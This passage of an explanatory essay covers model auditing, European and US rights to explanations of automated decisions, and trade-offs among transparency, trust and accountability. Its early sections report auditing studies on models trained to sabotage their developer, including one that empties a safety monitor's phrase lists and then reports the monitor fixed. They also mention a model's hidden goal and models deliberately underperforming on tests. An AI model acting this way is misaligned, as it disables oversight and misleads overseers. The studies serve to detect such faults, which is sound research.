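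The exemption is reasonable for someone studying how a network does arithmetic. It does not cover Amodei's hope for a scan that reveals dangerous models, which is a prediction about finding faults and has to be tested as one. Those tests have limits, however. When the agent missed the programming habit, the tool had found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use, so a more capable auditor might have succeeded with the same tool. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.

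### An audit before release

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing its models. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions. An automated agent put all five through test conversations and scored them. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to read the results without knowing which models were which.

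Bowman classified all five models correctly, although the agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. In one conversation, a user asks this saboteur to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing. It empties the lists of suspicious phrases that the monitor searches for, then reports that the monitor works again. The agent had also flagged bad behaviour in individual conversations with the other two saboteurs, but this evidence disappeared when it combined the results of thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

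The audit did not depend on looking inside the network, but one kind of explanation, the models' written reasoning, did contribute. In a conversation with one of the two saboteurs that the summaries missed, the model mentions its "actual hidden goal" in its reasoning. Such a statement is valuable evidence, even if written reasoning is often incomplete, because an auditor can compare it with what the model does. Its absence would be much less informative. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained these models to hide their intentions from auditors, and they leave catching models that do so to future work.

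### What an outside auditor can do

Everyone in these exercises had more access than a regulator or an independent auditor might get. The bank's engineers can read their network's weights, search the old loans it learned from and retrain it without a suspicious input. An outside auditor may only be able to submit applications and see the scores.

An auditor who can only submit loan applications and see their scores can detect some faults. She can send the same application with two different addresses and show that the score changes. She cannot find out which past loans led the network to score them differently, or repair the network. For language models, Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that she should first ask for control over the exact text the model receives. Their best tools need this control, which an ordinary chat window does not provide, but they do not need the model's weights.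 The tools also need a helper to generate many prompts, which she could supply herself.

Outside access to a model is sometimes not enough to find its faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with only this access failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Greater access does not guarantee success either. On the models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the agent's success by more than about two points.

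A developer also knows where to look for faults. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' study did most of their damage in tasks resembling Anthropic's internal work and behaved almost normally on most other tasks. An outsider who had never seen how Anthropic's staff use the model might not have thought to test it on that kind of work.

If a company gives an auditor explanations instead of access to its model, the auditor depends on the company's choices about how to produce them. For example, a bank could truthfully report that a refused loan applicant's income counted most against her, or that her missed payment did, depending on which other people it compared her with. An auditor who can run the model can make both comparisons.

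## Whether affected people can use explanations to challenge decisions

An applicant who is refused a loan has only the refusal and whatever the bank tells her, while an auditor with access to the bank's model can run it to test her suspicions. To challenge the decision, the applicant has to know that a model had a part in it, which facts about her the bank used, and why those facts led to a refusal. She also needs a standard to argue from, such as the law against discrimination or the bank's own lending rules, and a hearing from someone with the power to change the decision.

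Many people never learn that a model was involved. In a Dutch case reported by PPC Land (2026), a man named Jason kept missing out on viewings of social housing. He asked for his data and discovered that software had excluded him at the first stage because his income had been miscalculated. He knew what he earned, so he could spot the error without an explanation of the software. Of 1,480 residents given a similar story in a survey for the Dutch Data Protection Authority, only 36% thought an algorithm was probably or very probably responsible. The figure was 39% for a story about a person whom several large companies had turned down for jobs, and 87% for targeted advertising, where much less is at stake.

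### Contesting a decision and obtaining a better one

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and asking the decision-maker to change it. Recourse is a change the applicant can make to get a better decision next time. An explanation can be useful for one but not the other.

Suppose a loan applicant missed a payment only because the bank failed to process her transfer. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned another €450 a month. She can act on this, for instance by working longer hours. But she cannot use it to contest the refusal, because the bank does not mention the missed payment or give a reason for its rule, and it assumes that the refusal was correct.

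A different counterfactual might have helped. If the bank had told her that she would have scored 56 with no missed payment, she would have learnt that it held a misleading record. But that would have been luck, because counterfactual searches aren't designed to find mistakes in the records. A list of her inputs, with the points for each, would always show her the missed payment.

| To contest the refusal, she may need to know | "Another €450 a month would have been enough" | Her inputs and the points for each |
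|---|---|---|
| That the bank recorded a missed payment | No | Yes |
| How many points it cost her | No | Yes |
| Why it costs that many | No | No |
| Whether the rule puts some groups at a disadvantage | No | No |
| Who can reverse the decision | No | No |

Even the list would not help her argue that 15 points is too much for one late payment, or that giving points for years at an address is unfair to young people. To make those arguments, she would need the bank's reasons and evidence about other applicants.

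If the bank's record of a refused loan applicant is correct and its rule is fair, she has nothing to contest, and a counterfactual, which tells her what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan, may be what she needs. But a bank that offers only counterfactuals assumes that every refused applicant is in this position.

### When advice on recourse fails

The applicant cannot change some inputs, such as her age or a past late payment. Engineers can set the search program to keep these fixed, but if the model relied mainly on them, the search would produce little useful advice.

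Changing one factor can also change another. Suppose she moves to another city for a job that pays €450 more a month. The counterfactual assumed that everything else about her would stay the same, but the move resets her years at her address to zero. She loses the six points she had for them and scores 59 − 15 + 0 = 44, so the bank refuses her again. She would have needed a rise of €750 to reach 50. To warn her, the bank would have to know how people's jobs and addresses are connected, which its formula does not include.

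The model may change too. Suppose she stays where she is and waits a year for the late payment to stop counting. Under the old model, she would then have 50 points for income and 8 for four years at her address, a comfortable pass. But the bank has since retrained its model on newer loans, and a thousand euros of monthly income now earns 16 points instead of 20, so she scores 40 + 8 = 48. The original explanation was faithful to a model that the bank no longer uses. Unless the bank promises to honour its advice for a fixed period, the applicant bears the whole risk of a change in the model.

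### The right to explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers contesting decisions more than recourse. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

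An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

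Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. That phrase comes from the preamble, which guides courts in interpreting the regulation but is not binding by itself, so lawyers could dispute whether the right existed. For a long time the dispute had little practical importance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), France had a similar provision in the late 1970s and the EU adopted one in 1995, but authorities hardly enforced it, and cases became more common only after the GDPR took effect in 2018.

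### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), settled that the right to an explanation exists. A woman in Austria, whom the judgment calls CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had found her not creditworthy. Yet when CK asked about her score, the company gave her one that indicated very good credit. It told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

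The court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result. It said the main purpose of this right is to let them use their rights under Article 22, because a person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. However complex its system is, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data it used.

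Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had proposed that the company give CK its formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have had to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The Court of Justice did not adopt this proposal. It said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

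That is a counterfactual explanation, and it poorly serves the purpose the court had just described. The loan applicant who hears only about the extra €450 knows how a higher income would have changed the result, but she cannot contest the missed payment. A separate part of Article 15 partly fills this gap by entitling people to a copy of their data. With both the explanation and her data, she could find the misleading record herself, but she still could not tell from them whether the bank's rule was reasonable.

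The ruling is easier to satisfy with an interpretable model. The bank's three-term formula is simple enough to state in full on a page of plain text, with the applicant's own figures. With a neural network, the bank would have to choose a post-hoc explanation method without being sure that the explanation was faithful to the model.

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the ruling may calm people without helping them. Companies have an interest in avoiding blame, yet they write the explanations and choose what to include. Because the ruling leaves out technical information, independent experts may be unable to check what the companies say. He concludes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one.

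This goes too far as a reading of the law. The judgment requires the principles "actually applied", and it obliges Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between CK's real assessment and the good score it had reported to her. An explanation that misdescribed the model would not comply. But Metikoš is right about the practical difficulty. The court in Vienna had reason to doubt the company's account because a very good score plainly contradicts a refusal. A plausible false explanation would have aroused no suspicion.

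Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret, because access has to be decided case by case.

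Metikoš expects this procedure to cause delay because the authorities are already overloaded. CK's experience partly supports him. An Austrian court made a final ruling in her favour in October 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce it, reasoning that the company had already told her enough. More than five years after the ruling, the Court of Justice told the Vienna court what the law required but left it to resolve the dispute.

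### What a bank would have to say

In April 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority published draft guidelines that are more specific about what an explanation should contain. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), they require organisations to give a general explanation to everyone, usually before the decision, and a specific one to anyone who asks.

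In the loan example, the bank would tell all applicants that it scores income, missed payments and years at the current address, and roughly how much each counts. After the refusal, the applicant could ask for her own figures. The bank would then tell her that her income added 50 points, one missed payment took away 15, three years at her address added 6, and her total of 41 was below the pass mark. She would have everything in the right-hand column of the table above.

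The draft also accepts counterfactuals and statements about which factors mattered most, but warns that organisations may need to supplement them. It recommends a short first layer covering the person's rights and the most relevant data, with further detail for those who want it. The authority cites an Amsterdam ruling that words such as "may" and "possibly" are too unclear. An organisation that fears exposing trade secrets or letting people game the system can limit the explanation but cannot withhold it altogether. It must have a concrete reason, and must tell the person that the explanation is limited and why.

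These requirements would give a refused applicant close to what they need to find a factual mistake. They would reveal less about the reasons for the rule, because the bank would have to describe the algorithm's objective but not justify the 15-point penalty. The moral right that Vredenburgh proposes would require that justification. The authority accepted comments on the draft until 26 May 2026, and a final text could differ.

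### Decisions that a person signs

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank may be able to avoid it by having a loan officer make the final decision. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Ola, a ride-hailing company, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), no court had done this before. But drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated lost at first, because the court concluded that Uber's decisions were not fully automated.

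The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the Uber judgment in April 2023 and ordered the company to explain how it had used automation in its decisions about the drivers. Uber did not comply, arguing that it had to protect trade secrets. According to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*, an Amsterdam court then ordered Uber to pay €584,000 to two of the drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day that it did not comply.

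The Court of Justice made the exemption harder to use in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A credit bureau therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just because a lender issues the refusal.

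How much a human reviewer must do for their involvement to count remains a matter of judgment. In a 2025 draft, the Dutch authority required that reviewers have real power to overrule the algorithm and use that power when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The experiments on over-reliance matter here because, if explanations mostly lead loan officers to agree with the model, they could make a human review look better informed without making it more independent.

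In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that cooperated in the case, describes the practices behind the fine. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low customer ratings, with no human involvement. PPC Land reports that the authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

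Uber disputes this and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent removals and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, saying that low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. Sterling notes that large fines on technology companies often shrink or disappear on appeal.

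If the findings stand, they mainly uphold the right to human involvement. Even with a perfect explanation of how the software reached its decision, drivers would still have had a complaint, because nobody had checked the decision before their income stopped. The size of the fine is also weak evidence of how much explanations matter, since the authority did not divide it between the two infringements.

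PPC Land reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to change Article 22, the provision behind the fine, from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions.

### A second European right

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has its own right to explanation in Article 86. It applies to significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The affected person can ask that organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

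The two rights overlap, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Right to explanation*, a legal commentary, finds no significant difference in scope between them. *Déjà vu?*, which compares the two provisions, concludes that Article 86 gives people complementary protection. The wording supports the second view. If a loan officer makes her own decision with the help of a score, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but it is still based on the system's output. Under Article 86, an applicant could therefore ask what part the score played.

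It is less clear whether affected people can already request an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the start date for these rules moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, says in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the new dates concern the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading its start date did not change and it has applied since August 2026.

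A bank could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 because the provision that classifies them is in the postponed sections. Both arguments are reasonable, so an applicant who wants an explanation from a bank before then would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

Article 86 entitles affected people to an explanation but does not itself oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. Metikoš hopes that courts will interpret it more broadly, for example as requiring interpretable models when the stakes are high. He admits that this would be a radical departure from how the Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR.

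### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have long had to justify refusals, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination, entitles a refused applicant to the specific main reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the required score. The reasons must be factors the lender used, but the lender need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant.

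To choose the main reasons, the lender has to compare the applicant with others. The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one comparison, such as with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In the loan example, this choice decides whether income or the missed payment comes first. That model has only three inputs, so the notice would probably list the missed payment either way. But the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so if the model had dozens of inputs, the choice of comparison could decide whether the notice includes the one factor she could have disproved.

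A Regulation B notice lists the factors that counted most against a credit applicant, so it is more useful to her for finding mistakes than a single counterfactual would be. But Regulation B does not entitle her to a new decision by a person, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR often does.

In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in guidance that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific reasons. The bureau can withdraw this guidance, but lenders would still have to give reasons, because the law and the regulation require it.

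California and Colorado have rules on automated decisions that are due to apply from January 2027. California's will let people ask a business about the logic of a significant automated decision and its outcome for them.

The United Kingdom, by contrast, has made automated decisions easier to justify while keeping ways to challenge them. The law firm Mills & Reeve writes in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make automated decisions on the basis of their own legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. Organisations must still inform people about these decisions and offer a way to contest them, including human review.

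### Who uses these rights

Many people may never challenge an automated decision because they do not know they can. PPC Land reports that 37% of respondents to the Dutch survey did not know of their right to human intervention in automated decisions, compared with 11% who did not know that they could ask what an organisation does with their data. Real knowledge is probably lower. The survey also included an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed that it existed, so some of those who recognised the right to human intervention may have been guessing.

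Of the 1,480 respondents, 19% had experienced an adverse decision, such as a refused loan or a blocked account, that the organisation could not explain. Respondents were not asked whether a computer had made the decision. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% (about 14 people) went to the data protection authority and 39% made no complaint. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could, 27% did not know where or how, and 18% saw no point.

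These figures come from members of a citizens' panel, of whom 15% answered, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part. They also rely on people's memories and do not cover how the complaints ended. But they suggest that better explanations would not have helped most of those who did not complain, because these people did not know where to go or were not confident that complaining would achieve anything.

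In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) studied cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU and found recurring disputes over which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. They expect the same questions to arise under the AI Act, which leaves many of them unanswered. CK's case and the Uber cases fit this pattern, since the parties spent years arguing over whether the company owed an explanation and how much it could keep secret.

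A study of cases cannot show how often people succeed, because most people who give up or settle never appear in such a study. Successful cases are also unlikely to be typical. The complaint that led to Uber's fine came from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Worker Info Exchange brought the case over the two dismissed drivers, in support of a union. Someone who has been refused a single loan seldom has such help. Vredenburgh's proposal to provide free access to experts would address this lack of help more directly than another explanation method would.

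None of this evidence shows whether people with explanations overturn more decisions than people without them. Researchers could test this by having a lender give some refused applicants only the result, some a counterfactual, and some their inputs with the points for each, then counting the appeals each group made and won. The rulings for CK and against Ola do not settle this, because they were about access to an explanation. CK's victory did not give her the phone contract, and the drivers who complained about Uber may have to sue separately for lost income. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

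## Where transparency, trust and accountability conflict

Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) expect explanations of automated decisions to help people appeal and, among other things, to make the decisions more legitimate. These two aims can conflict, because an explanation that persuades a refused applicant that the decision was legitimate also makes her less likely to appeal.

Transparency is the availability of information, and accountability is an arrangement in which someone must justify a decision to others who can impose consequences. A bank can have transparency, accountability or its customers' trust without the other two. If it publishes its loan formula but hears no appeals, it is transparent but not accountable. Customers may trust a bank that tells them nothing. A bank that opens its records to a regulator with the power to fine it is accountable, even if the public never sees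 them.

### Explanations and the wish to appeal

In a 2026 study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional confidence in the process averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

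These figures come from a press release, UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. The study behind it is probably *Explanation matters*, a 2025 workshop paper on the same subject listed on Trinity College Dublin's staff page *Professor Brian Barry*. The press release does not mention any difference in quality between the rulings participants imagined. The results therefore show that explanations made people less inclined to appeal, but not whether the people discouraged were those with sound rulings.

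A court could reasonably welcome the results. Losing a case does not mean the judge was wrong, and people who understand why they lost can avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal. The researchers attribute the rise in trust mainly to people feeling respected, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. That percentage is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers controlled who got an explanation but not who felt respected. Still, if respectful treatment is part of a fair procedure, the explanations may have made the procedure fairer as well as more popular.

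On a less favourable reading, explanations also calm people who ought to appeal. Suppose a court makes 100 decisions against people, 20 of them wrong, and 60 people appeal when they get no explanation. The table compares two explanations that each reduce the number of appeals to 45.

| | No explanation | Explanation that reassures everyone equally | Explanation that helps people recognise mistakes |
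|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 20 wrong decisions | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Appeals against the 80 right decisions | 48 | 36 | 29 |
| All appeals | 60 | 45 | 45 |

The first explanation leaves three more wrong decisions unchallenged, while the second leaves four fewer. The two would look equally good to anyone who saw only the total. An average intention to appeal has the same limitation. To tell the two readings apart, researchers would have to introduce mistakes into some decisions and test whether people given explanations were more willing to appeal those than the correct ones.

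One reason to take the less favourable reading seriously is that people can feel respected because a court took the trouble to explain its decision, even if the explanation is false or doesn't help them find a mistake.

A larger experiment suggests that people at least respond to what an explanation contains. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three invented decisions by public authorities, about an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants saw only the outcome. Others also read that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", what the general criteria were, or how the criteria applied to the case. Half of each group believed that a person had made the decision, and the other half believed that a machine had.

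In a study by Henning and Langenbach, decisions seemed fairer when the reasons given were about the individual case than when they were abstract. Reasons about the individual case raised the perceived fairness of machine decisions more than that of human decisions, and in some cases almost closed the gap between the two. This fits the idea that people want to know that someone considered their case. But Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves rather than taking them from a working system, so participants could not have found out whether the reasons were faithful. A detailed but false reason might have raised perceived fairness just as much.

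*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) also found that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, and that a hearing and more interpretable decisions reduce the difference. The preference seemed to depend mainly on how accurate and thorough people believed human judges to be. If an explanation makes an AI judge seem more thorough without making it so, people will trust it more than they should. This is the problem of over-reliance again, but among the people with the most to lose from a mistake.

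All three studies used imaginary cases, and litigants may behave differently when their own money or freedom is at stake. *AI and justice* (2026), the Nuffield Foundation's review of the evidence, concludes that evaluations of AI in the justice system cover efficiency well but provide much less evidence on fairness, whether people understand what happened to them, and whether the procedure is legitimate.

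### Disclosure without an audience

Publishing information does not make anyone answer for a decision. Ananny and Crawford argue that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it or having the power to change it. Kemper and Kolkman argue that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience of people who are able and willing to question what they see. If a bank published its formula for assessing applicants along with a million past decisions, most applicants could do nothing with them, but the bank could respond to any complaint by pointing out that the information was already public.

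Disclosure can weaken accountability by moving the work of finding faults from the bank to people who cannot do it. Martens and colleagues similarly warn that explanations may create an illusion of accountability while nobody examines the real reasons for a decision.

Published documents also go out of date. After the bank retrained its model, a thousand euros of income earned 16 points instead of 20, so anyone relying on the old formula would have been checking a model that no longer existed. Smith and colleagues cite research that criticises fixed documents for this reason. They also cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards, which found their information uneven and often lacking.

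Disclosure can still work when few people read it. It is enough to reach one competent person who has a reason to look and a way to act on what she finds. In Australia, a relatively small group of campaigners publicised how the benefits algorithm averaged people's income, and many more claimants could then correct their debts. This is a reason to fund such people rather than to publish less.

Another problem arises when the bank chooses the explanation and its own conduct is in question. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in such disputes because the party that provides them has an interest in the result and considerable freedom to shape it. If the applicant's missed payment was the bank's fault, the bank could still truthfully name income as the main reason for the refusal by choosing the comparison that puts income first.

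A law could stop the bank from choosing the comparison used in its explanation, either by fixing the comparison in advance, which Regulation B does not do, or by letting the applicant choose it. Either rule would make the explanation more useful as evidence without requiring the bank to reveal anything more about the model.

### What disclosure costs other people

Some explanations reveal facts about other people. If the bank explains a refusal by showing similar past applicants who failed to repay, an applicant in a small town may recognise a neighbour. Averages can also reveal personal information. Suppose the bank tells one applicant that the ten recent applicants who narrowly passed earned €2,600 a month on average. A week later, an eleventh has narrowly passed and the average is €2,700. The total has risen from €26,000 to €29,700, so anyone who sees both averages and knows who the eleventh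 person is can work out that she earns €3,700 a month.

The bank can avoid this by using larger groups, rounding its figures or describing a typical applicant instead of a real one. The most useful explanation for contesting a refusal lists the applicant's own inputs and the points for each, so it contains nobody else's data. Privacy is harder to protect if she wants to know whether the bank treats other people as it treated her, because any answer depends on their records. A regulator could examine those records and publish the result without naming anyone.

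### What disclosure costs the bank

Explanations can also reveal a company's secrets. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000, which reveals the bank's income threshold. If a model is as simple as the one in the loan example, a few such answers would reveal the whole model.

The refused applicant had two ways to reach exactly 50 points: another €450 a month, or another four and a half years at her address. A thousand euros must therefore count for as much as ten years. Now suppose that a man who earns €2,000, has missed no payments and has lived at his address for two years learns that he needed another €300. A competitor who knows all three answers, and knows that the bank uses a weighted sum, can work out this rule:

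10 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 7.5 × missed payments + years at the current address ≥ 25

This is the bank's formula divided by two, and it approves exactly the same people. The bank therefore cannot give exact counterfactuals and keep a simple formula secret for long, though a three-term formula is hardly worth protecting. A neural network with hundreds of inputs would take far more answers to copy. A complex model that took years of data collection and development is more likely to be worth protecting, but its decisions are also the hardest for applicants to understand.

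Companies that develop large AI models have become more secretive, according to one measure. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored these companies on 100 indicators since 2023, and Smith and colleagues report that the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. They add that companies disclose little about training data, especially copyright and licensing, and that many do not reveal basic facts such as a model's size. However, an average can drop even if no company reveals less, because the questions have become harder or less open companies have been added. The index also measures disclosure, so a high score would not show that anyone could use the information or hold the company to account.

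Smith and colleagues list several reasons companies may have for withholding information, including competition, intellectual property, security, and exposure to legal claims such as copyright infringement. These reasons deserve different treatment. A company that hides its methods from a competitor may still be accountable to a court, but hiding training data because an author might sue is a way of avoiding accountability, which is a reason against allowing the secrecy.

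Secrecy can also leave a judge unable to explain her decision. *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making* (Dancy and Zalnieriute, 2026) draws on case law and interviews with judges and lawyers to argue that transparency is essential to keeping judges accountable, and that relying on predictive AI is not always compatible with transparency. A judge who relies on a COMPAS score whose calculation is a trade secret can state the score but not the reasons behind it, however open she wants to be.

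But commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold information from everyone. The Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case already lets a court or regulator examine alleged trade secrets and decide what to pass on. This slows the process, but it gives the bank an option between publishing its model and explaining it to nobody.

### Gaming the criteria

People who know how a model scores them may change their behaviour to score higher. The refused applicant was 9 points short. If the bank did not check how long she had lived at her address, she could claim eight years instead of three and pass with 51 points. If every applicant claimed ten years, time at address would add 20 points to every score and no longer help the bank distinguish between applicants. The bank would then lend to anyone whose income and missed payments came to at least 30 points.

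But many responses to an explanation are harmless or good. An applicant who pays her bills on time because missed payments count against her becomes a safer borrower and gets a higher score. The harm from disclosure depends on whether people can change an input without changing the risk it is meant to measure. The bank can check incomes against payslips, and it already holds its own payment records. The address is the weak point, because people can lie about it and it may have no effect on whether they repay.

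Secrecy is also an imperfect defence. A loan broker who submits hundreds of applications can work out the criteria by trial and error, and then only applicants who can afford a broker benefit. The bank would do better to verify the address or stop using it. It could find out how serious the problem is by publishing its criteria in one region first and comparing the number of false claims there with the number elsewhere.

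Fraud detection is a harder case. If a bank tells customers which payment patterns it treats as suspicious, honest customers gain little and thieves learn what to avoid. The bank can't easily switch to other signs, because it would have to disclose those too. It makes sense to withhold the general criteria from the public, but a customer whose account the bank has blocked still needs to know which payment led to the block. Otherwise she can't show that the payment was legitimate.

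### Complete explanations and short ones

An explanation may fail because it contains too much. Martens and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan and receives a list of the 100 most important inputs, when another $200 of income would have got her the loan. They note that detail useful to developers may overwhelm end-users, while a simplified version may not satisfy a regulator.

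For a model with 100 inputs, even that list would be incomplete if the inputs affected one another. There are 4,950 pairs of inputs, and any pair might have a joint effect, as when a missed payment counts for more at a low income. Nobody could keep all this in mind, so a short explanation has to leave most of it out, and whoever writes it decides what to omit.

Suppose the applicant's score is 40 points below the average, and the four inputs that lowered it most account for 3 points each. A notice that listed only those four would explain 12 of the 40 points. If the missed payment the bank wrongly recorded lowered her score by 2 points, it would not be on the list, although correcting it might get her the loan if she had only just missed the cutoff.

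How much information a person can take in depends on what she is using it for. An applicant might never understand how 100 inputs combine, but she can read a list of 100 facts about herself and notice a false one, much as people check a bank statement without understanding how banks work. A short explanation for people who want to improve their chances and a full list for people who want to check the facts would serve both purposes. The draft Dutch guidelines recommend a similar layered approach. Layers do not help someone who needs to understand a complex model as a whole, because the full account is still too complicated.

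### Different information for different people

Many of these conflicts arise because people assume that the bank must show everyone the same thing. In the loan example, it could divide the information like this:

| Person | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own inputs and points, the reasons for the rule, where to appeal | Correcting mistakes and challenging the rule |
| Loan officer | The kinds of applicant for whom the score predicts badly | Deciding when to overrule it |
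| Regulator | The formula, past applications and their outcomes, and the means to run the model | Comparing groups and checking what the bank tells applicants |
| Public | The general criteria and the regulator's findings | Judging the bank and the regulator |

This division protects other customers' privacy and most of the bank's secrets, and nobody receives more detail than they can use. The applicant still needs information herself, because only she knows that the bank failed to process her transfer. The regulator can compare groups of applicants, but if the bank gave information only to the regulator, that mistake would probably go uncorrected.

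Private disclosure also requires the public to trust the regulator. If she never reports a fault, outsiders cannot tell whether the banks are behaving well or she is not looking for faults. She can make her work easier to check by publishing her methods, the number of models she has tested and the penalties she has imposed, none of which would reveal a bank's formula. A court that can review her decisions adds another check, though its judges may also have to examine some evidence in private.

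Trust and accountability still conflict, however the bank divides the information. An honest explanation of a bad model should make people trust it less, and a working appeals process will sometimes embarrass the bank. A bank that wants only as much trust as its model deserves can accept both, but one that wants trust regardless has a reason to prefer explanations that reassure people over those that help them find mistakes. Giving the regulator more information will not remove that motive, but the regulator could count how many wrong decisions applicants successfully challenge under each kind of explanation, and require the bank to use the kind that works better.

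## Why methods and needs remain apart

A bank that wanted to help its loan officers and applicants would find plenty of explanation methods but little evidence about which ones help. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that this is because researchers developed methods before settling what the methods were for or how to tell whether they succeeded.

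### What researchers publish

Part of the evidence comes from a survey of 617 conference papers from 2023 and 2024, in which a language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Demonstrates a practical benefit, such as finding faults | 76% |
| Tests whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Proposes a new measure of explanation quality | 17% |
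| Defines the aim formally | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

Three-quarters of the papers claim a practical benefit, while about one in nine tested anything on people. These figures are compatible, because a researcher can show that an explanation led to a more accurate model without recruiting anyone. But showing that an explanation helps loan officers requires testing it with loan officers, or at least with people doing a similar task.

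The language model agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and 25 answers spread over 20 questions are too few to judge how well the model did on any one question. The 77% would still be a majority after many corrections, but the two figures of 11% are less secure because the error rate in the sample is as large as those shares.

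The sample also covers more than the post-hoc methods that Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise. The language model classed a quarter of the papers as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes, and half as mainly about models that are interpretable by design.

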